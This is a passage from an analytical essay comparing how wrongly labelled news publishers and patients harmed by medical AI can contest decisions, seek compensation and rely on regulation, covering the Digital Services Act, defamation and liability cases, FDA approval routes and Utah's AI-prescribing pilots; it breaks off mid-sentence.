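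The website's editor has no such certifier. Tests of the classifier depend on labels that fact-checkers often disagree about, the company holds the classifier's track record, and fabricators keep changing their methods. Unlike the Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model, she can't run her own test.

The patient also has a doctor to trust. In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley distinguishes trust from reliance. A burglar may rely on a homeowner to leave for work at nine, but a patient trusts her doctor, who is supposed to care about her interests and has a duty to serve them. Hatherley concludes that people can rely on an AI system but can't trust it. A patient who can't judge a diagnostic program can still trust her doctor to question it. The platform has no comparable duty to the website, so the website's editor needs reasons more than the patient does.

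The reliability defence does suit one task, which is labelling copies of a post that a fact-checker has already rated. Anyone can check whether a copy matches the original, so the platform doesn't need to explain how its software finds matches. The publisher may still dispute the rating.

### What a classifier can give as a reason

If nobody has checked an article before, the platform could give the editor several kinds of reason for the label, some more useful than others.

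The easiest explanation to produce is a list of the words that most influenced the score. For the hospital story these might be "concealed", "deaths" and "contaminated". Hatherley and colleagues discuss the medical version, in which a program highlights the part of a breast scan that led it to classify a patient as high-risk. Even if the highlighted features look relevant, they give a doctor who disagrees with the classification little reason to change her mind. The editor is worse off, because a story about concealed deaths has to mention them, so she can rewrite the headline but can't rebut the list.

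An editor can challenge the reasons for her news website's rating. If the rating service marked the website down for having no corrections policy, she can point to the policy or publish one. But proving that the website's story about a hospital is true would not change the rating, because the rating was not based on that story.

Retrieved evidence is much easier to challenge. Suppose the platform tells her that the hospital denied the report on Tuesday and that the drug is not on the regulator's recall list. She can reply that the hospital is the accused party, that the list was last updated a month ago, and that she has an internal memo about the deaths. A reviewer can check each point without knowing anything about machine learning.

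Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system reached its judgement, from a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the judgement is a good one. A language model's account of its own reasoning may not be accurate, so a list of sources could be a poor explanation of the score. But if the sources show that the story is false, they still justify the label, however the model arrived at it. If they don't, the platform should withdraw the label.

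Disclosure can help people who fabricate news as well as those who report it. If a platform returns a score and a list of influential words, a fabricator can post drafts from throwaway accounts and change the words until the score falls below the threshold. One of the artists whom LeeYouk interviewed about detecting AI-generated pictures similarly expected people to regenerate a picture until it escaped detection. A fabricator who learns that comments expressing disbelief raise the score can arrange for friendly comments. A system that checks claims against evidence is harder to evade, because the fabricator would have to plant false sources where the system will find and rely on them.

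The reasons for a label that most help an honest publisher are generally the ones that least help a fabricator. A platform could give every publisher the evidence against its article and let independent auditors examine the model's weights and threshold in confidence. The risk of evasion isn't a reasonable ground for disclosing nothing. American insurers that run private Medicare plans must publish their internal criteria for covering treatment, even though doctors could word their requests to fit.

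### From notice to correction

In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) ask what a patient would need to know to challenge a result. They note that EU data protection law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, and argue that this right is useless if all a person can say is "I disagree". They list 13 pieces of information the patient would need, grouped by what she might contest. The table adapts this list to the demoted article.

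| What is open to challenge | What a patient can ask | What the website would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | Which kinds of data the system used, and where they came from | Whether the score used the text, the site's record or readers' comments |
| Bias | What data the system learned from, who labelled them and which tests for bias it passed | Whose verdicts supplied the labels, and how often the classifier wrongly flags small local sites |
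| Performance | How accurate the system is and how anyone knows, what the diagnosis rests on, what the alternatives are and what would change it | How often flags like this one are right, what evidence counts against the story, and what would lift the demotion |
| Division of labour | What the system did, what the professionals did and who is responsible | Whether anyone read the article, and who can reverse the decision |

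None of this requires the developer to explain the model's inner workings or accept a less accurate model. The doctor must tell the patient that an AI system gave advice, but has to provide the rest of the list only if the patient contests it. Ploug and Holm limit their list to healthcare, where everyone is supposed to be acting for the patient, and suggest that fields with conflicting interests might need stronger requirements. News is such a field, since a platform may care more about its advertisers than about a small website, so publishers should get at least what is on the list.

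In the hospital story, the platform would start by telling the website, on the day of the demotion, what it has done and on what evidence. If the website has to infer the demotion from a fall in traffic, it has probably already lost most of the story's readers. Cochrane at least learned that Instagram had restricted its account, but it never learned why.

The editor then answers the evidence, but her best proof may come from a nurse who would lose her job if the hospital identified her. A patient who contests a diagnosis gives private information to a doctor who must keep it confidential, whereas the editor would be giving her source's name to a technology company. The platform should therefore have to justify its label, rather than require her to prove the story. If the evidence on both sides is weak, "unconfirmed" is a more accurate label than "false".

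Someone who took no part in the original decision reviews the case without seeing the classifier's score. If this reviewer agrees with the editor, the platform needs to restore the post, remove any strike against the website, lift the restriction from copies that other people shared, and change the label in the training data. If the label isn't corrected, the classifier may learn from the mistake and flag the website's follow-up story.

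Undoing the effect on readers is harder. Those who saw a "false" label may still doubt the story after the platform removes the label, because people often keep relying on information they know has been withdrawn. The platform has a record of who saw the label, so it could send them a short correction. Other people never saw the story because the platform had demoted it, so a correction to the label would not help them. They need to see the story itself near the top of their feeds, with a note explaining the delay. Similarly, when hospitals discover a faulty test, they contact the patients who received wrong results as well as repairing the machine.

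### Rights under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has turned several of these steps into legal rights. Its Digital Services Act has applied to most online platforms since February 2024.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to give a statement of reasons when it restricts a post for being illegal or breaking its rules. The platform must describe the restriction, the facts behind it and the law or rule it applied. It must also disclose whether it used automated means and explain how the user can challenge the decision. Demotion counts as a restriction, but a label that doesn't reduce the post's audience may not. A platform might also argue that a post's low place in the feed was the result of ordinary ranking and not a penalty. Only the person who posted the item receives the statement, so users who didn't see the post because of the restriction would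 not be told about it.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform about a decision, free of charge. The platform must reverse the decision if the complaint shows that it was wrong, and may not leave complaints entirely to software. The right also covers people who reported a post that the platform decided to keep.

According to Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in two years, and the platforms overturned about 30% of them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) puts the number of reversals at almost 50 million. For a person to spend ten minutes on each complaint, the platforms would have needed about 4,700 people working eight hours every day for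 those two years.

The 30% is not an error rate, and neither is the share of COVID-19 posts that Meta restored. It also combines decisions by software with decisions by people, and covers far more than misinformation. For news classifiers, the useful figure would be the reversal rate for automated misinformation decisions alone. Platforms could calculate this rate because they already have to record whether they used automation.

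Under Article 21 of the DSA, a user can take the dispute to an independent body. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, stresses that these bodies must be impartial and charge users nothing or a nominal fee. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of them eligible.

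| Outcome of its decisions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It saw the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| It saw the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| The platform did not supply the content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |

When the centre saw the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. But in most cases it didn't see the content, and a win by default shows only that the platform failed to send it. Platforms must engage in good faith, but the centre's decisions aren't binding, and it still lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry them out. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues also identify platforms' limited participation and information-sharing as constraints on the system. Some of them work for another dispute body, so they have an interest in its success, but the default decisions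 support their finding.

The 59% rate is less encouraging for the website than it seems. Of the nearly 600 removals that Appeals Centre Europe examined, only 12 concerned misinformation, and it sided with the platform in all 12. Twelve cases are too few to show that platforms usually get misinformation right, but the high overall rate comes from other subjects. The centre began accepting disputes about demotion and warning screens only in March 2026, so its results provide very little evidence about the restrictions that a news classifier most often triggers.

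Its decisions took 65 days on average. That may be tolerable for a photographer who wants a picture restored, but by then the hospital story is old news, and patients may have been taking the drug for another two months.

Agence Europe reports that 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms rather than the law. The dispute body, Appeals Centre Europe, accordingly reviews whether a platform applied its policies correctly, with some reference to human rights, which is a narrower question than the editor's. If the platform's policy allows it to demote unconfirmed health claims, the website could lose its appeal even though the story is true.

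### Second opinions and insurance appeals

A patient who doubts a diagnosis can take the same scan to another doctor, usually before anyone treats her. She chooses the doctor, who has no stake in defending the first opinion, and she makes the final decision. Lim and colleagues discuss a proposal to use AI systems to provide a limited form of second opinion. If the system's output differs from the judgment of the doctor in charge, another doctor resolves the difference.

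The editor can ask a second fact-checker to review the story, but the platform doesn't have to accept the answer. A second classifier would help even less if it had learned from the same fact-checks as the first, because the two would tend to make the same mistakes. A platform could still copy the proposal by sending an article to a person whenever two differently built systems disagree. This would happen quite often, because the models that Horne, Nevo and Smith tested must have frequently contradicted each other.

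An appeal against an insurer is the closer comparison, because the insurer, like the platform, made the decision and has an interest in the outcome. In 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the company used these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary, that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that those who did won about nine times in ten. UnitedHealth said that the program only guided the people who made coverage decisions.

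Those figures come from one side of a lawsuit, but the wider pattern is similar. In 2023, private Medicare plans fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to KFF, an American health research organisation. Patients appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of the decisions they challenged. Not all the refusals involved an algorithm. About 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged, and if a quarter of them were wrong, there were more than twice as many wrong refusals left in place as refusals reversed on appeal.

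An appeals process corrects mistakes only for people who have the time and knowledge to use it. Sick people often lack both, and so does a local website with two employees. To find its other mistakes, a platform has to recheck a random sample of uncontested decisions and reverse the wrong ones without waiting for a complaint.

American insurance appeals have some features that Article 21 lacks. A Medicare patient whose health is at risk can generally get an answer within 72 hours. If a private Medicare plan upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer, whose decision the plan must carry out. A Medicare patient who appeals a hospital discharge in time can usually stay, without paying for the extra days, until the reviewer decides.

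A platform could treat news in the same way. It could stop demoting the hospital story while an appeal was pending and attach a note that the hospital disputes the story. Fabricators would appeal too, to keep their stories circulating, so the platform might withdraw the privilege from publishers that repeatedly lose appeals. It shouldn't reserve the privilege for well-known outlets, because they have other ways to reach readers and the local website may have none.

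## Who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose the website wins its appeal, and the platform withdraws the "false" label from the story about the contaminated drug. The website has still lost two months of advertising income, and some patients have kept taking the drug. The editor may want an apology, an explanation or compensation, and different people may owe her each of these.

### Four meanings of accountability

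In a hypothetical case, a pharmacist gives a patient the wrong tablets because a factory put them in the wrong bottle. The pharmacist helped cause the patient's illness but isn't to blame, because she couldn't have known about the mistake. A factory worker who skipped a check is to blame. The factory's owner has to pay, even if he had told everyone to follow the procedure. The regulator may also require the factory's safety manager, who was on holiday that week, to explain what happened.

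People might call any of the four "accountable". Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, also identifies a looser meaning, behaving well. A technology company that promises to be accountable may mean only this, without committing to explain or pay for anything.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame for what they do, and called this the responsibility gap. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. The engineers who train a news classifier choose the data and the training method, but they don't write the rule that makes the words "concealed" and "deaths" raise the hospital story's score. The moderator who approves the label sees the score but had no say in how the classifier produces it. The classifier itself can't deserve blame. So no one both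 controlled and understood the decision, and it would be unfair to blame anyone for it.

The usual reply is that people chose to build the system, buy it and rely on it. They may not have foreseen a particular mistake, but they could foresee mistakes of that kind. The hypothetical classifier described earlier flags 5,900 articles, of which 4,950 are genuine. A platform that demotes every flagged article can't predict which publishers it will harm, but it can predict roughly how many. A driver who speeds through a village every morning doesn't know whom she will hit either, and that doesn't excuse her. If the platform never measured its error rate, it also chose not to know. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that people can settle who will answer for a system's mistakes before they release it, so a gap in responsibility is never simply a result of the technology.

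A program may miss a rare form of a disease even if its developer tested it thoroughly, the hospital checked it on its own patients and the doctor used it carefully. Probably nobody is to blame in that case. But medicine had blameless accidents long before it had computers, and an insurance fund can compensate a patient without blaming anyone. Mishra similarly argues that hospitals can use opaque programs accountably without being able to explain how the programs reach their results.

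In practice, responsibility for a mistake is often hard to assign because many people contributed to it. Helen Nissenbaum described this in 1996 as the problem of "many hands", and also noted how readily people blame the computer. Madeleine Clare Elish describes cases in which people instead blame whoever was closest to the machine, however little that person could have done. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A moderator who had thirty seconds to approve the label on the hospital story could easily become one.

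### The labels on posts about a Kyiv monastery

In June 2026 Facebook and Instagram marked accurate posts about a Russian attack on Kyiv as false. The Kyiv Independent's *How one questionable photo fueled confusion over Russia's attack on Kyiv Lavra* (2026) traced the labels to a fact-check by the news agency AFP. On the night of 14–15 June, a Russian drone had hit the cathedral roof at the Kyiv Pechersk Lavra, a historic monastery. Two of the three images AFP examined appeared to show photographers setting up their equipment before the attack, and Russian propaganda channels used them to claim that Ukraine had staged the attack. Euronews (2026) also reported that images of this kind were fake. The third showed the monastery in flames. All three seem to contain a SynthID watermark, a hidden mark indicating that a picture was generated or edited with AI.

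But the fire was real. A spokesman for the Orthodox Church of Ukraine had posted the third picture that night after someone sent it to him, and many Ukrainian outlets had republished it. On 25 June Instagram flagged a post by The Kyiv Independent that included the picture. "False information" labels then spread to posts with genuine photographs and accurate reports. SBS's *How do social media platforms fact-check content, and is it working?* (2026) reports that a Sydney woman who had shared the news received a notice that Meta's fact-checking partner had found her post false.

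People at AFP made the original judgement, and something in Meta's systems extended it to other posts. Meta blamed a "technical error" without naming the system. The fault was most likely in the software that copies fact-checkers' ratings to matching posts. Instagram's *Reducing the distribution of false information* describes automatic image matching for this purpose. There is no evidence that a classifier assessed whether the posts were true. The case therefore shows how software can misapply a human verdict, but it isn't evidence of how well machine learning detects fake news.

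AFP seems to have been right about the images it examined. Its fact-checkers helped cause the labels, because without them Meta would have had no rating to copy. But they would be to blame only if they had told Meta to apply the rating too widely, and nobody has reported that they did.

The engineers who built the matching software had to decide how similar two posts must be before one receives the other's rating. If the rule is too strict, a fabricator can escape the label with a small edit, but if it is too loose, a genuine photograph of a burning cathedral may match a fake one. In June 2025 a Facebook page posted a video that appeared to show destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa. The Oversight Board found it very similar to a video that AFP had already identified as AI-generated. Six users reported the post, which received more than 700,000 views, but Meta didn't review it. Meta avoids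 loose matching for written claims because a small difference in wording can make a false claim true. Images call for the same caution, since real and fake pictures of the same fire can look alike.

On the available facts, Meta bears most of the blame for the labels on the Ukrainian posts. Nobody has reported that a reviewer looked at the posts before the labels appeared. If none did, it was because Meta had decided a software match was enough to demote a post, keep it out of recommendations and sometimes stop it from earning money. Repeated ratings also count against the whole account, so an outlet that covered the attack thoroughly risked losing readers for its other stories. Meta could have tested its software on genuine photographs of events that fabricators had imitated.

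Meta removed the ratings, but its explanation was too short for anyone to check. Some Ukrainian users suspected the company of suppressing news of Russian war crimes, and the words "technical error" did little to reassure them. Meta gave a better explanation in October 2026, after it took down the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI*, a spokesman said the next day that network security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in sudden bursts, at about four times the earlier volume, and had treated this as bot traffic. No fact-check was involved, but the episode shows that Meta can sometimes trace an automated mistake within a day.

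### A missed diagnosis at the eye clinic

Suppose the man with diabetes has a damaged retina, but the program classifies the photograph of it as healthy. The clinic tells him to return for his next routine screening, and by then he has lost much of the sight in one eye.

If a doctor also examined the photograph, the man can sue the doctor for malpractice. He has to show that a reasonably careful doctor would have done better, and that this would have saved his sight. The doctor can't escape liability just because the program agreed. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that American law therefore encourages doctors to stick to standard care and use AI mainly to confirm it. This protects patients from bad advice, but they also lose out when the AI is right to depart from usual practice. The incentive may change as using AI becomes part of standard care.

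In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% if the system had missed it too. A radiologist who expects juries to react this way has a legal reason to accept what the AI flags even when she doubts it, which could make automation bias worse.

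The clinic is normally liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example if it installed the program without testing it on photographs from its own camera, or copied another clinic's threshold. Researchers have reported that Epic's second sepsis model needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold would now have little excuse.

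Suing the manufacturer is harder in the United States. Product liability law covers defective designs and inadequate warnings, but courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, though some have begun to. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a claim against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed, but only over defects in the app, not the ideas its chatbots expressed. If a doctor uses the program, the manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor. In many states, the patient also has to show that a safer design was feasible, which is difficult if he can't inspect the model.

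In 2024, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reviewed American court decisions about harm from medical software and found very little about AI itself, so lawyers still have to argue from cases about older kinds of software. Contracts can also shift liability. Ross Koppel and David Kreda warned in 2009 that companies selling medical records software used "hold harmless" clauses to make hospitals and doctors liable, even for faults in the software.

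The European Union has made it easier for patients harmed by defective software to claim compensation. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured patient has to show that the program was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect once the patient has shown that it is likely. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The European Commission also proposed a directive on negligence claims involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

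Some systems screen for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor reading the retinal photograph. Since 2019 the American Medical Association has held that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and insure themselves against it. IDx, which made the first such system for retinopathy, took out malpractice insurance. Johnson had this kind of advance arrangement in mind.

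Most injured patients receive no compensation. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined New York hospitals in 1984, fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligent care filed a malpractice claim.

### Why a wrongly labelled publisher gets less

The table compares the man's options with those of the website, assuming that both are in the United States.

| Who contributed to the mistake | What the man can do | What the website can do |
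|---|---|---|
| The doctor or fact-checker | Sue for malpractice | Sue for defamation, though courts tend to treat ratings as opinion |
| The clinic or platform | Sue for its own negligence or its employees' | Sue, but face the platform's immunity, editorial rights and terms of service |
| The software developer | Sue under product liability law, with difficulty | Very little, because product liability rarely covers lost income or reputation alone |

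Part of the difference is that the law generally protects people's bodies more firmly than their income or audience. Even the new EU directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim under it. A patient who kept taking the contaminated drug has a physical injury, but to hold the platform responsible he would have to prove that he would otherwise have seen the story and stopped.

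American platforms also have immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, which forbids courts to treat a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Courts have applied this immunity to decisions to remove, demote or leave up posts. But a platform writes or adopts its labels itself, so it may have to defend them under its own right to free speech instead.

A platform's protections under Section 230 and the First Amendment can conflict. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), which concerned a ten-year-old who died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking "challenge", a federal appeals court reasoned that Section 230 doesn't protect a platform's recommendations if they are its own expression. The same reasoning would do little to help a website whose story a platform demoted. If the demotion counts as the platform's expression, the platform may lose its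 immunity under Section 230 but gain protection under the First Amendment, as the Supreme Court suggested in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

The website has also accepted terms of service. Facebook's American terms have for years offered the service "as is" and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the past year. European courts may be less willing to defer to such terms. In 2024 an Amsterdam court held that X had broken its contract with Danny Mekić, a researcher whose account it had made harder to find without telling him. Article 54 of the Digital Services Act also lets users claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the act. But a platform that gives reasons, handles the complaint properly and still reaches the wrong answer may not owe any compensation.

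### Fact-check labels as opinion

American defamation law requires a false statement of fact. In *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered labels that Facebook had put on two videos by John Stossel, a journalist with more than a million Facebook followers. Facebook labelled one video "partly false". The other argued that bad policies were the biggest cause of California's forest fires in 2020. Facebook labelled it "missing context" and linked to an article by the fact-checker Climate Feedback. The article rated as misleading the claim that forest fires were caused by poor management and not by climate change. Stossel objected that he had never made that claim and that the video acknowledged that climate change played a role.

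Stossel alleged that the fire video had received nearly 1.2 million views before the label and almost none afterwards. After the second label, he said, his advertising income fell from about $10,000 a month to about $5,500. The court didn't test these figures, because it dismissed the case in October 2022 without a trial. It also didn't decide whether Section 230 protected Meta.

The judge held that Climate Feedback had given its "subjective interpretation" of the fire video, and that readers could follow a link to the facts behind the label, according to the law professor Goldman (2022) in *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Its Fact-Checking Explanations*. Legal Newsline reports that the judge also said calling a process a fact-check doesn't turn its result into a statement of objective fact. Because Stossel is a public figure, he would also have had to prove that the defendants knew the labels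 were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The judge also granted the defendants' motions under a California law against suits that chill public debate. That law generally makes the losing plaintiff pay the defendants' legal fees, which a small website would have to consider before suing.

The conservative commentator Candace Owens lost a similar case against two fact-checkers, Lead Stories and *USA Today*, over posts about the counting of COVID-19 deaths. According to the Free Speech Center, Lead Stories had rated one of them "Hoax Alert" and "False". The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in *Owens v. Lead Stories, LLC* (2022). But the trial judge had rejected Lead Stories' argument that Delaware's courts had no jurisdiction over it, holding that it should have expected its articles, "as used by Facebook", to have legal consequences there. A fact-checker can therefore be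 answerable for a label even though the platform applied it.

The *Stossel* ruling makes sense for a disputed judgement with a link to its reasons. It is less convincing for the second label. That label came with a notice that independent fact-checkers had found "some factual inaccuracies", which most readers would take as a statement of fact.

Other courts have been stricter. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2023), a federal appeals court ruled that a security company was stating facts when its software called a competitor's program "malicious" and a "threat". In 2020, an appeals court in Karlsruhe, Germany, ruled against the fact-checker Correctiv over a "partly false" rating that appeared on Facebook with a magazine's article. Correctiv had rated an open letter about climate change that the article reported on, but readers could easily have thought the rating applied to the article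 itself.

The labels on genuine photographs of the Kyiv fire resemble the Karlsruhe case more than Stossel's, because whether AFP examined a particular photograph is a matter of fact, whereas whether a video lacks context is a matter of opinion. An American outlet might therefore have had an arguable claim, although Meta's correction would have limited the damages. A well-known outlet would also have to prove that Meta knew the label was false or was reckless about whether it was true, which is hard if software applied the label before anyone at Meta had seen the post. A private figure usually has to prove only negligence. If a court treated the local website as a private figure, a platform that had labelled its story "false" based on an uncorrected score of 0.83 would have some trouble showing that it had been careful.

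### Whether platforms should pay for wrong labels

The main argument for stronger liability is that the platform is the one able to prevent the mistakes. It chooses the threshold, the matching rule and how long reviewers get, while the website controls none of them. At present wrong decisions cost the platform little, so it has little financial reason to avoid them. Reviewing all 5,900 flagged articles in the earlier example would cost about $295,000. If reviewers caught nine in ten of the wrong flags, they would spare 4,455 publishers. The review would pay for itself if the platform owed each wrongly flagged publisher more than about $66. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal records, so a publisher with a right to payment may also learn why it was flagged.

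Critics object that liability would push platforms to remove too much or to stop checking. Which risk arises depends on what platforms are liable for. If they had to pay for false posts they left up, they would remove anything doubtful, since people whose true posts were removed could do little about it. A federal appeals court gave this as a reason for reading Section 230 broadly in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). If platforms had to pay for wrong labels, the cheapest response would be to label nothing. This is a real danger, since Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States even without such liability. A rule that covered labels but not demotion could be worse, because platforms could replace visible warnings with secret demotion. Fact-checking organisations, which are mostly small, could go bankrupt defending cases they would eventually win.

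American medicine faced a similar problem with vaccines. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over alleged injuries led several manufacturers to stop making them. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. A tax on vaccines now pays for the fund, at 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

Platforms could pay into a similar fund, and a publisher that won an appeal would receive its lost advertising income without having to sue. If contributions depended on company size, a platform couldn't reduce its contribution by giving up fact-checking, but it couldn't do so by making fewer mistakes either. The fund would therefore need to charge more to platforms with high error rates, measured on a random sample of their decisions. In the United States, a compulsory scheme might not survive a First Amendment challenge,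 but a platform could promise the same payments in its terms of service.

The website could then recover its two months of income. The patients who kept taking the drug would be much harder to compensate, because nobody could show which of them would have read the story.

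## Approving, releasing and monitoring a system

In the United States, a company generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, before it can sell the eye clinic a program for reading retinal photographs. A platform can label news without anyone's permission, so it can switch on a new classifier, or lower the threshold of an old one, on the afternoon that the story about the contaminated drug appears.

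### Permission for clinical software

The FDA has three main routes to market for medical devices. Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, usually requires clinical trials. De Novo review is for new kinds of device that carry less risk. The 510(k) route requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new trial on patients. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's list through 2025 took the 510(k) route. A hospital that buys a cleared program therefore can't assume that anyone has shown that it helps patients. IDx's retinopathy system, one of the exceptions, went through De Novo review in 2018 after a trial with 900 patients at ten sites.

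Some software escapes device review altogether. In 2016 Congress excluded certain programs that support doctors' decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. A law firm's analysis, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), lists the four conditions:

- The program doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
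- It makes recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so needn't rely mainly on the program.

The retinal program fails the first condition. A sepsis alert would probably fail too, because the FDA treats software as a device if its recommendation needs a response within a day or so.

The January 2026 guidance is looser than the 2022 version it replaced. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the FDA will no longer enforce its device rules against an otherwise exempt program for recommending a single option, if only one is clinically appropriate. But a doctor who sees one option may not realise that the program has ruled out others. Cooley criticises the agency for citing only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute to support its concern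 about automation bias. The mammogram experiment described earlier would have been much better evidence.

The fourth condition suggests a useful distinction for news between tools that show fact-checkers their evidence and tools that give them only a score.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires an independent certifier, called a notified body, to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment before it goes on sale. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for such software, including rules on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 August 2028. The act doesn't list news classifiers among its high-risk uses.

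Manufacturers also have duties after a device goes on sale. In the EU, they must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if somebody has died. The FDA can order a recall. It also lets a manufacturer agree in advance how it will update a model, so that it doesn't need a new application for each planned change.

These rules fit a program with one narrow task better than a language model that can discuss any illness. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. One idea in its discussion paper is to treat such a system a little like a trainee doctor. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the system would first take benchmark tests and then have to confirm its performance in clinical use. Regulators would evaluate the finished product users see, not the underlying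 model alone. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the discussion paper isn't even draft guidance, and that its ideas for monitoring released devices may need new legal powers.

A news platform could start testing its finished product as a whole immediately. A language model's good score doesn't show that the model will work well with a particular search engine, threshold and warning label.

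### Staged autonomy in Utah

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who haven't visited a doctor. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time, if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. Patients consent, fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The system can choose only from a list of approved treatments that patients apply to the skin.

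Oversight loosens in three stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes from the company's account:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
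3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involved a side effect or that the system passed to a person.

Accounts of the pilot's details differ. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) mentions one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The state's description, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is closer to the company's.

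To move up a stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time, cause no serious adverse events and miss no "hard stops", which are rules that make it refuse a case or hand it to a person. For example, it may not prescribe to anyone who is pregnant, under 18 or severely affected. The state must also approve the move in writing. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription.

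A hundred patients is a small test. If the system agreed with physicians in 95 of 100 cases, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If 3% of patients would have a serious reaction, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100. This uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams, whose risks doctors already know well. Automation bias could also inflate the agreement rate if physicians see the system's recommendation before deciding for themselves.

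An earlier Utah pilot uses a system from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for its suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the incidents reported so far had posed no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients. But the agreement's original test for letting the system advance was weak, because it required only 250 prescriptions in total, and nearly all of those could have been for a few common drugs. The state now requires 250 for each group of drugs.

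Utah may not have had final authority over either pilot. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system was a medical device that needed FDA review. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the FDA declined to comment on the renewal pilot, saying it was outside the agency's responsibilities.

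Accountability is clearer for prescriptions than for news labels. Every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, and the company must insure itself against malpractice claims or set aside money for them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also forbids companies to disclaim liability broadly in their terms of use. Facebook makes roughly that kind of disclaimer when it caps its liability at $100.

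### What platforms run without approval

No regulator in the United States or the EU has to approve a news classifier before a platform uses it. Platforms have changed their labelling programmes substantially since 2025, mostly on their own initiative. Meta still combines professional fact-checkers with automatic demotion and matching outside the United States. In the United States it uses Community Notes, which don't reduce a post's distribution as a fact-checker's rating did. TikTok started a similar American programme, Footnotes, in 2025 and said it would also keep its professional fact-checkers.

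X has the oldest of these programmes, and its method amounts to an approval test for each note. Contributors rate notes as helpful or not, and a note appears on a post only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues described the calculation in 2022. The algorithm predicts each rating as

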